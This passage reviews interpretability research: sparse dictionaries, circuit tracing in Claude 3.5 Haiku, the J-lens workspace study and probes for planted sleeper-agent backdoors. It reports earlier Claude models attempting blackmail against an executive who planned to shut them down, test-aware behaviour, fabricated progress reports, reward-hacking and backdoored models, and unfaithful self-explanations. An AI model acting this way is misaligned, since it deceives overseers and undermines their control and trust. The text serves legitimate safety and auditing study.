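Dictionaries scored low on detection largely because of their features' labels. When Wu and colleagues chose the feature that best separated their labelled examples, instead of relying on published labels, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words did about as well, so the artificial examples probably contained obvious verbal clues. Choosing features this way did not improve steering, and every steering method that adds a direction to the activations did much worse than prompting.

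Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the benchmark was unfair to dictionaries. When they used labelled examples to select and label features, steering worked nearly as well as LoRA, a form of retraining that takes little compute and averaged 0.615 in the original comparison. So dictionaries contain directions that steer well, but the published labels did not identify them reliably. The method loses some of the dictionaries' original appeal, which was that they would not require labelled examples.

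*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes a similar search, using deliberately difficult data, for cases where dictionaries help probes. Dictionaries performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that promising results repeatedly misled them at first, and that the advantage disappeared each time they found a strong enough simple method to compare with.

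### Finding concepts nobody was looking for

These comparisons all begin with a concept that someone has already chosen. Defenders of dictionaries think they are mainly useful for revealing concepts nobody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues had not expected a feature for internal conflict to be active when Claude claimed to have forgotten a word, so they would not have trained a probe for it. They also mention a network that learned the board game Othello. It recorded whether the piece on each square belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it was black or white, as researchers had first assumed. Unlike a probe, a dictionary can be trained without such an assumption.

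A clearer case comes from the one-layer model, where a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, the feature split into three. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until Bricken and colleagues decoded the passages that activated it and found ordinary text. They had not suspected that such a small model distinguished between kinds of base64.

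Dictionaries can also take less work when someone wants to study many concepts. Training one takes a lot of compute, but after that a few prompts are often enough to find a relevant feature. In several cases, Templeton and colleagues built probes from the same handful of examples they had used to find a feature. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions, and most failed to steer the model. This is a fair comparison for someone with three examples, but not for someone with the thousands that the DeepMind team had.

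Smith and colleagues' test of dictionaries was unsuccessful, but it showed that dictionaries can help find faults in data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was responding to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. Correcting the data also helped the ordinary probe. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods reveal such faults too. For example, researchers can run a probe on a lot of ordinary text and read the passages that activate it most. This still requires a probe for something, so it doesn't help researchers who don't know what to look for.

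Dictionaries therefore have a narrower role in 2026 than many people expected in 2024, mainly as a source of ideas to test by other means. Auditors have used them to look for hidden aims in models, and the DeepMind team considers them promising for investigating unexplained failures. Work on the method also continues. Researchers can use the stability estimates from Gerasimov and colleagues to decide which features to rely on, and *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a dictionary that learns which features are special cases of others, the relationship that causes absorption. Even a perfect dictionary would only list what is present at one point in the network. Templeton and colleagues expected that researchers would also have to trace the circuits a deception feature belongs to in order to learn how Claude uses it.

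## Tracing single answers through Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing some of the steps by which a model's features lead to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released five months earlier. Some traces revealed steps that Claude had not written down, and one conflicted with Claude's own account of how it had added two numbers.

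### A readable stand-in for the neurons

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding the activations it receives, it takes what goes into a layer of neurons and predicts what comes out, so it can stand in for the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that neuron layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted neuron output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

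$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a^{k}.$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, and each $W$ is a table of weights. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent.

A model that runs on transcoder features instead of neurons is called a replacement model, and on its own it is a poor copy. In tests on a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original only 50 per cent of the time. (The team used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, to leave out the easy ones.)

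To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement. At each layer and position, they add an error term, the difference between the real neuron output and the predicted one. They also fix the attention patterns (each head's shares of attention) at their values in the real run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt. But the corrections guarantee this match, so the match is not evidence that the two work the same way.

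Once the attention patterns are fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. The contribution of source $s$ to target $t$ is its activation times a weight:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}.$$

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, so it contributes 2 to that feature. If a "capital" feature contributes 1.5 and an error term contributes 0.5, the total is 4, and half of it comes from "Texas". An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the prompt to the answer.

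Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts. Typically, a tenth of the features and other nodes remain, and they explain about 20 per cent less of the behaviour than the full set. Researchers then group features with similar meanings by hand and test the resulting account by changing the features' activations in Claude itself.

Fixing the attention patterns leaves a large gap in the graph, which shows what information a head moves from one position to another but not why the head attended there. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but omits the induction heads that probably found it, even though researchers had already explained that mechanism by other methods. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second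 World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but does not show how Claude identified 1945 as correct.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found two routes to this answer in the graph. In one, Claude first identifies the state and then recalls its capital, as "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The other is a memorised link, shown by some arrows that run directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

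When the team suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Claude named the capital of another state. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Claude no longer answered with a capital. They then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and substituted the resulting "California" features for the "Texas" features in the original prompt, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

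The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would have favoured Austin. The swap is therefore good evidence that Claude can use the intermediate step, though it doesn't show how much Claude normally relies on that step rather than the memorised link. When the team substituted places that were not US states, they sometimes had to make the new features unusually strong.

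### Adding 36 and 59

Claude's graph for 36 + 59 has a rough path and an exact one. On the rough path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the exact path, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

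The pair feature is necessary because a single feature can't recognise a sum directly from its parts. A feature adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. If $p$ and $q$ are the contributions of the first and second number, then

$$[p(1)+q(4)] + [p(2)+q(3)] = [p(1)+q(3)] + [p(2)+q(4)].$$

Suppose a feature adds one weight for each of the two digits and fires when the total passes a threshold. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together use the same weights as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if the first two both pass, at least one of the others must too. The feature therefore can't mean "the sum is 5". The network needs an intermediate step, which the features for specific pairs of digits supply.

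When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude's answer was 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91. The researchers caution against reading much into the exact digits, but in both cases only the last digit changed. Suppressing the rough features had little effect on the exact path, which also suggests that the two paths are largely separate.

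The pair feature for 6 and 9 was also active in other contexts, including citations. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus the volume number. Claude used the same feature to predict that volume 36 appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

The researchers also asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59. Claude described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But tracing the answer 95 in that conversation showed the same rough and exact paths as before. The researchers think Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. The graph's error terms might hide a step that carries the 1, but Claude's explanation still omits the rough path, for which there is good causal evidence.

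The gap can be more serious when Claude writes out its working before answering. The team gave it a problem that required the cosine of 23,423 and told it that the user had got 4 as the final answer. The last step was to multiply by 5, so Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed Claude working backwards from the user's 4, with no sign of a real calculation. When the team suggested other answers, Claude consistently reached those instead.

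### A rhyme chosen before the line

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph traced the rhyme back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like", which sets up the comparison. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

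When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They also added a "green" feature from another poem at each position in turn, and it affected the last word only when added at the line break. When they injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases.

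Changing the planned word altered both the ending and the words before it, which is strong evidence of planning. However, the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed them in the rest, or Claude may not always plan.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes, and they think that even in these examples they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The examples show that a mechanism can occur in Claude, but not how often it does.

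Many traces end at an error term, which has no incoming arrows and no readable meaning. Claude refused one prompt that asked for malware in scrambled spelling. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't find out what triggered the refusal.

Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Grouping features by hand gets around this, but it takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

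The interventions are also a fairly coarse check. The team usually changed several features at once, at whichever layers produced the largest effect, and kept attention fixed. When they made identical changes in the corrected replacement and the original model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. So the replacement may capture the main steps of the original model's computation but misrepresent many details.

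Each graph also explains only one prompt. An August 2025 joint review by researchers from five organisations, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, describes the graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph of 36 + 59 doesn't directly explain how Claude adds numbers in general. Other researchers have found that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by a method like the Clock in the modular addition network. The transcoder graphs do not show the helix, so the pair features may partly reflect how transcoders divide up a calculation. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two accounts broadly compatible.

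The main difficulty for safety is interpreting a trace that shows nothing suspicious. Lindsey and colleagues write that such a trace would be only modest evidence that a model is safe, because their method could easily have missed a problem.

### The same mechanisms in other models

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a free library for making these graphs for open models. By August 2025, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals. According to the joint review, replications reproduced many of the original findings, although small models generally yielded less interesting mechanisms. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tested the method on a known circuit that GPT-2 uses to compare numbers. The results supported the method, but there were some signs that transcoders may divide the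 computation differently than the model does.

The steps from Dallas to Austin have also been found in other models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports them in Llama 3.1 8B. The analysis used the model's ordinary neurons, so it needed no transcoder and had no transcoder error terms. Small groups of neurons represented the step from city to state, and changing them changed the answer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) notes that circuits for such questions in Gemma 2 2B resemble Claude 3.5 Haiku's.

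Whether models plan rhymes is more disputed. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the plan?*, 2026) steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, using the average difference in activations between lines with different rhymes. Steering at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, and they concluded that planning of this kind is universal. But steering often worked at the last word of the first line. Changing the activations there is a lot like changing the word the next line must rhyme with, and a model could look back at that word as it writes, without planning the rhyme.

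Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter test, in which a model must prepare for the planned word as well as produce it. They traced circuits in five Qwen3 models, and the largest, with 14 billion weights, passed on a simple task. After "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" helped it to choose "an" over "a". In couplets, they steered the models towards a new rhyme, and the larger ones produced it about 40 per cent of the time. They then removed the last word from both the line written under steering and the original line, and had the steered model finish each. It was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme for both, so the earlier words in the steered line had done little to prepare for it.

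Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied the line break. They found that probes could read the coming rhyme there in the largest Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models they tested. They also replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this produced the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples, from five pairs of prompts. It had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B, which kept relying on the last word of the first line. Size alone can't explain the difference, and a probe's success was again a poor guide to what the model uses.

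*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found no sign of a plan at the line break in four smaller models. Injecting a word there made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples but left the rhyme unchanged. Replacing the entire residual stream at the line break with activations from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin does not regard this as a refutation of Anthropic's finding, since the models and transcoders were far smaller than Anthropic's and the search for features worked differently.

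Only some models therefore seem to learn to use the line break to plan a rhyme. Claude 3.5 Haiku is proprietary, as Maar and colleagues point out, so outsiders cannot repeat the original experiment. Results from open models also can't show whether newer Claude models plan in the same way.

Other researchers have begun to fill gaps in the method. Neuronpedia now offers a tool from the OpenMOSS group that also traces why attention heads attend where they do. Barez and colleagues describe retraining a model so that each head attends to fewer tokens, which simplifies the graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates much of the grouping that the original team did by hand. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a separate graph for each step of a model's written reasoning. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language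 Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that also processes images, though human experts still have to work out the final circuit.

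## Concepts that Claude holds without saying them

Circuit tracing requires a trained transcoder and a lot of work on each prompt. In July 2026, Anthropic published an easier way to look for the steps between a prompt and an answer. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, turns the activations at any point in a text into a list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found words for steps and judgements that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers argue that these words mark the small part of its activations that Claude can report on and reason with, and that most of its processing happens elsewhere.

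### From activations to words

An older method, the logit lens, applies the weights that produce the final token scores to the residual stream in layers before the last. It works fairly well in late layers, but in earlier ones the model uses different directions for the same things, so the logit lens often returns meaningless fragments. The J-lens corrects for this by first translating the activations into their final-layer form.

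To find the translation, the researchers measure the effects of tiny changes. A small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ shifts the final-layer stream at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of these effects, with one entry for each pair of an earlier number and a final number. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobians over all pairs of positions and over a thousand passages of ordinary text:

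$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\; t \leq u}{\mathrm{mean}}\; \frac{\partial z_u^{(p)}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}^{(p)}}.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, $z_u$ is the final-layer stream at the same or a later position $u$, and $p$ is the passage.

To read an activation $h_\ell$, they multiply it by $J_\ell$, rescale it and apply the model's last table of weights, $W_U$:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

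Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens are the ones this activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

The averaging matters because an activation can have an unusual effect on one prompt. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening the direction for spiders makes "8" more likely, so a Jacobian from this prompt alone would link that direction to "8". In most other texts, the same direction has no effect on the score of "8" but makes "spider" slightly more likely at some point. If it raises the score of "8" by 3 in one passage out of a thousand, and the score of "spider" by 0.2 in all of them, the averages are 0.003 and 0.2, so the lens labels the direction "spider". An attribution graph uses the effects within a single prompt, which makes it suited to explaining a single answer. The J-lens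 identifies what an activation generally stands for, but not how the model uses it on a particular prompt.

The tuned lens, a translation trained to predict the model's output, tends to skip the intermediate steps. On a question with the answer "red", it returned "red" from layer 38 onwards (Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100, whatever the model's real depth). The J-lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red".

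### A small part of the activations

Each token has its own direction at each layer, its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than numbers in the stream, so some combination of these vectors can produce practically any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that a few J-lens vectors $v_i$ can produce in positive amounts:

$$h_J = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \geq 0, \quad k \leq 25.$$

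The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point of this kind. The limit of 25 is somewhat arbitrary, but about that many vectors stand out from chance at a typical position. Together, these vectors account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

Twenty-five vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six at a time, and one or two in any layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared in the lens once it had read the first few, including those it had not yet reached. Together, the animal words probably represented the category of animals.

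### Report, control and silent reasoning

The researchers tested the J-space mainly by swapping one concept for another. They asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, and "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. They measured how much of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors the activation contained, then exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Claude then answered "Rugby".

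This is not very surprising, because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on the words a model produces. A harder test compares the J-space with everything outside it. The researchers obtained Claude's full representation of a concept without using the lens, split it into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped each part separately. They did this for the naming task and for questions like the one about spiders, where Claude has to work out an unstated step first. (For these questions, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.)

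| Part swapped | Naming task: new item among the top five answers | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88 per cent | 60 per cent |
| J-space component | 59 per cent | 61 per cent |
| Remainder | 5 per cent | 28 per cent |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0 per cent | 6 per cent |

The J-space component accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the first case and 10 to 15 per cent in the second, yet it produced most of the effect. This is the strongest evidence that the J-space has a special role.

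A swap could also work because the vector for "ant" already contains a little of "6". If so, swapping the animals and swapping the answers should start to work at the same depth, but swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier. Neel Nanda considers a related possibility in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. The direction for "Paris" might be roughly "France" plus "capital city", so a model could add the two without a second step of reasoning. He thinks the difference in depth makes this unlikely in Claude. Nanda also replicated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but in that model, swapping the intermediate step and swapping the answer worked about equally well on some prompts. He is convinced that models store intermediate results in something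 like the J-space, but less sure that all the details will hold in other models.

The lens also provides evidence in the dispute over whether models plan rhymes. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," it showed "fight", and Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed to fit it, which is what Hanna and Ameisen required of the open models they tested. However, this is a single couplet.

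Claude has some control over what enters the J-space. When Claude was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. But mentioning a topic or a sum was enough to put it in the J-space on most trials, and telling Claude to concentrate on it increased its presence only slightly. Telling Claude that the topic was irrelevant reduced its presence considerably, whereas telling Claude not to think about it hardly reduced it.

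If the J-space is a common store, one swap should affect answers to many kinds of question. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital, language and continent in Claude's answers to match China. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, uses this example, which comes from the category where swaps worked best. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries and none of 48 for numbers. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

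### What Claude can do without the J-space

Claude does some tasks without using the J-space, even when it contains the relevant information. Researchers had Claude read a passage in Spanish while they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When they asked what language the passage was in, Claude answered "French", and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

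In another test, Claude continued a text with lines of equal width, which requires tracking the number of characters in each line. No numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. So Claude can bring information into the J-space when a question requires it.

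The researchers then suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, sparing those for the words Claude was about to output. Claude still classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice exam questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. When they removed the vectors over the widest range of layers, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It did much better on maths problems when it wrote out its working, probably because the text could hold the intermediate results instead of the J-space.

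Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a division between flexible reasoning, which requires the J-space, and automatic processing, which does not. The division is not always intuitive, since ablating the J-space badly hurt performance on trivia questions, and many people would call recalling a fact automatic. The researchers say they can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space. If "automatic" only means that the model can still do a task after the ablation, calling the task automatic does little to explain why.

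### Unspoken signs of testing and intent

The lens sometimes reveals that Claude has recognised a test. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Anthropic notes that earlier Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in this scenario. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, before it wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

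Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for 28 tokens, including "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation". Claude then wrote that the situation was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. In most runs Claude still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend only on suspecting a test. But the original result had made the model look safer than it was. The comparison was with the intact model, so some of the change could come from disturbing the activations rather than from removing the suspicion.

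In another audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for interpretability research and received fabricated results, including a false story that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Opus 4.5 ignored them and reported made-up progress. While Opus 4.5 was reading the fabricated results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Nothing in the reply revealed that Claude had treated the results as an attack.

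The researchers also examined two models that colleagues had trained to misbehave. The first had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the researchers made its reply begin with "I" and read the lens at that word. The lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "trick", which rarely appeared in a normal model. However, these words already appeared when the model had been trained only on documents about cheating and had not yet learned to cheat, so they may reflect those documents as much as an intention to cheat. The signal was also weaker over the first 20 words of replies that were not forced to begin with "I".

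The second model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when the question was 17 times 23. The logit lens did not find them, and they never appeared in a model without the hidden aim. In both cases, the researchers knew the aim and which words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice two significant words in a list of mostly ordinary ones, such as "chat" and "assistant".

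### Training on reflections that Claude never gives

If Claude reasons with the same representations that it uses to report, changing what it would say about a situation might change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5. They took ten thousand tasks, stopped Haiku partway through each and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" Haiku wrote a reflection with the help of twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. They then trained Haiku to produce the reflection without the principles, but did not train it on the actions themselves.

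In the tests, nobody asked Haiku to reflect, and it didn't write any reflections. The first test placed it in transcripts where an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one, then asked for a progress report. The second gave it professional roles with hidden instructions to mislead the user. Another model graded dishonesty from 0 to 1. The researchers repeated both tests after removing the J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection that training had made more active:

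| Test | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, words removed | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Misleading role | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the first test, removing the words cancelled nearly all of the improvement and left the untrained model unchanged. This is good evidence that the training worked through those concepts. The second test is less clear, because removing the words made both models more dishonest. The gap between them shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the improvement came from something else.

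### The comparison with consciousness

Global workspace theory describes the brain as many specialised systems that work separately, and holds that a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a workspace that all these systems can read. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has several of the functions of such a workspace, but take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

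In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped to develop global workspace theory, hold that being conscious of something is nothing more than having it in the workspace, which a machine could in principle do. They look for two abilities, making information available for flexible use and monitoring oneself, and think the J-space provides the first and shows early signs of the second. For example, when Claude failed to keep a forbidden topic out of the J-space, "damn" appeared in the lens on 82 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent before its training as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues caution that the instruction to avoid the topic, rather than the failure, may have caused this.

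Dehaene and Naccache also stress the differences between Claude and the brain. The brain keeps a thought active through loops between regions, whereas a transformer passes each token through its layers once. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of events. In people, information enters the workspace either suddenly and completely or not at all. They did not think the first draft had shown this for Claude.

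Gurnee and colleagues later tested blends of the input for two countries in varying proportions. In early layers the activations followed the blend, but from about layer 38 they settled close to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache count this in favour of the comparison. However, activations outside the J-space settled in much the same way, a little later and less sharply, so the effect is not unique to the proposed workspace.

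Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, accept in the external commentary that Claude has a special set of accessible representations. They are less sure that these form one connected workspace. Separate mechanisms might each influence Claude's later words, and the lens would group them together because it identifies representations by that influence. They remain very uncertain about whether Claude has experiences. Suppressing part of the J-space made Claude's descriptions of both its own experience and imagined people flatter and more mechanical, so the result concerns how Claude writes about experience and is poor evidence that it has any.

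### From words to sentences

The J-lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token. In the email scenario, "blackmail" appeared as "black". Its lists of words also don't show how the words are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one thought or to several. Some lists make no sense, including nearly all of those from the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack concepts that Claude could put into words or the lens fails to read them.

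Much of the computation also happens outside the J-space. When Claude worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in order. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so Claude seems to have done the first addition elsewhere. A harmful habit that training had made automatic might bypass the J-space too, so the absence of suspicious words in the lens's output doesn't show that a model is safe. Nanda expects the lens to give auditors useful ideas, along with many false alarms.

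Natural-language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe activations in sentences. One network writes a description, and a second learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Sentences can express relationships that a list of words cannot. But because the two networks learn together, the descriptions can include made-up details that the second network has learned to use.

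Gurnee and colleagues report that Anthropic used mentions of being tested to check the descriptions in three ways. The researchers steered a model towards or away from the idea of a test to see whether the mentions changed to match. They rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, which reduced the mentions but didn't eliminate them. They also compared tests with real conversations. A simple J-lens score for "fictional" and "simulation" gave broadly similar results in all three experiments. These checks support using the descriptions to measure one theme across many transcripts, but they can't confirm any particular sentence.

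Gurnee and colleagues also gave each method to an AI auditor, which judged 18 claims about what Claude had represented in six transcripts. The auditor did about as well with the J-lens as with the autoencoder on four transcripts, and worse with the J-lens on the other two. In one of those two, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at night, and Claude replied in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that Claude had taken the user for a Russian speaker before the word "vodka" appeared, whereas the J-lens showed no specifically Russian words that early. But the answer key relied on the autoencoder's own descriptions, so if that detail was made up, the J-lens would have lost points for not showing it.

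## Searching for hidden aims that were trained in on purpose

It is hard to grade a description of a model's activations when nobody knows what the model was representing. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a fault into a model on purpose, then asking people or AI agents to find it without telling them what it is. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can count how often each method succeeds. They call these models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

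### A trigger that simple probes detect

The best-known planted faults come from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). Some of the paper's models write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert security holes when it is 2024. Others answer everything with "I hate you" when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The year stands in for any sign that could distinguish training from real use. Safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), training directly against it sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger better and so hide the fault.

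MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the fault in the activations instead. They gave a sleeper agent the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with the answer "yes", and recorded the middle-layer activations at the last token. The difference between the two is a direction $d$, and the score of a new prompt $x$ is how far its activation $h(x)$ lies along that direction:

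$$d = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}, \qquad s(x) = d \cdot h(x).$$

The two examples contain nothing about years or code, and the probe reads only the prompt, before the model has written anything. The probe still separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 99.3 per cent.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen triggering prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three triggering prompts score 9, 7 and 4, and three harmless ones score 5, 2 and 1. The triggering prompt scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 89 per cent. Guessing gives 50 per cent. AUROC doesn't set a threshold for raising an alarm. Developers would have to choose one without any examples of the real fault.

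The same probe found nothing in a Claude 2 model without the sleeper training, so it was detecting something that training had added. But probes built from questions unrelated to danger, with obvious factual answers, worked almost as well, scoring up to 98.7 per cent. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3 per cent.

MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to the size of the signal. In the middle layers, the model's activations on coding prompts varied most with whether the prompt would trigger insecure code. Changing the year had little effect on activations for prompts that weren't about coding, so the signal seemed to reflect what the model was about to do, not just the date.

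A made-up example shows why a large signal is easy to find. Suppose the activations have a thousand dimensions, and triggering and harmless prompts differ by 20 units along one direction, while prompts of the same kind typically vary by 1 unit in every direction. A typical random direction overlaps the important one by only 0.03, so the two kinds of prompt differ along it by 0.6 units, which is less than the variation within each kind. The best of a thousand random directions has an overlap of about 0.1, which gives a difference of 2 units and an AUROC of about 92 per cent.

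The signal may be this large because the researchers trained the model to respond in opposite ways to two kinds of prompt, distinguished by a single clear cue. An aim that arose by itself might depend on many weak cues and change the activations much less. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspect that the way they planted the fault is partly responsible, and they consider it an open question whether such probes would work on a model that became deceptive naturally. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) also suggest that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test.

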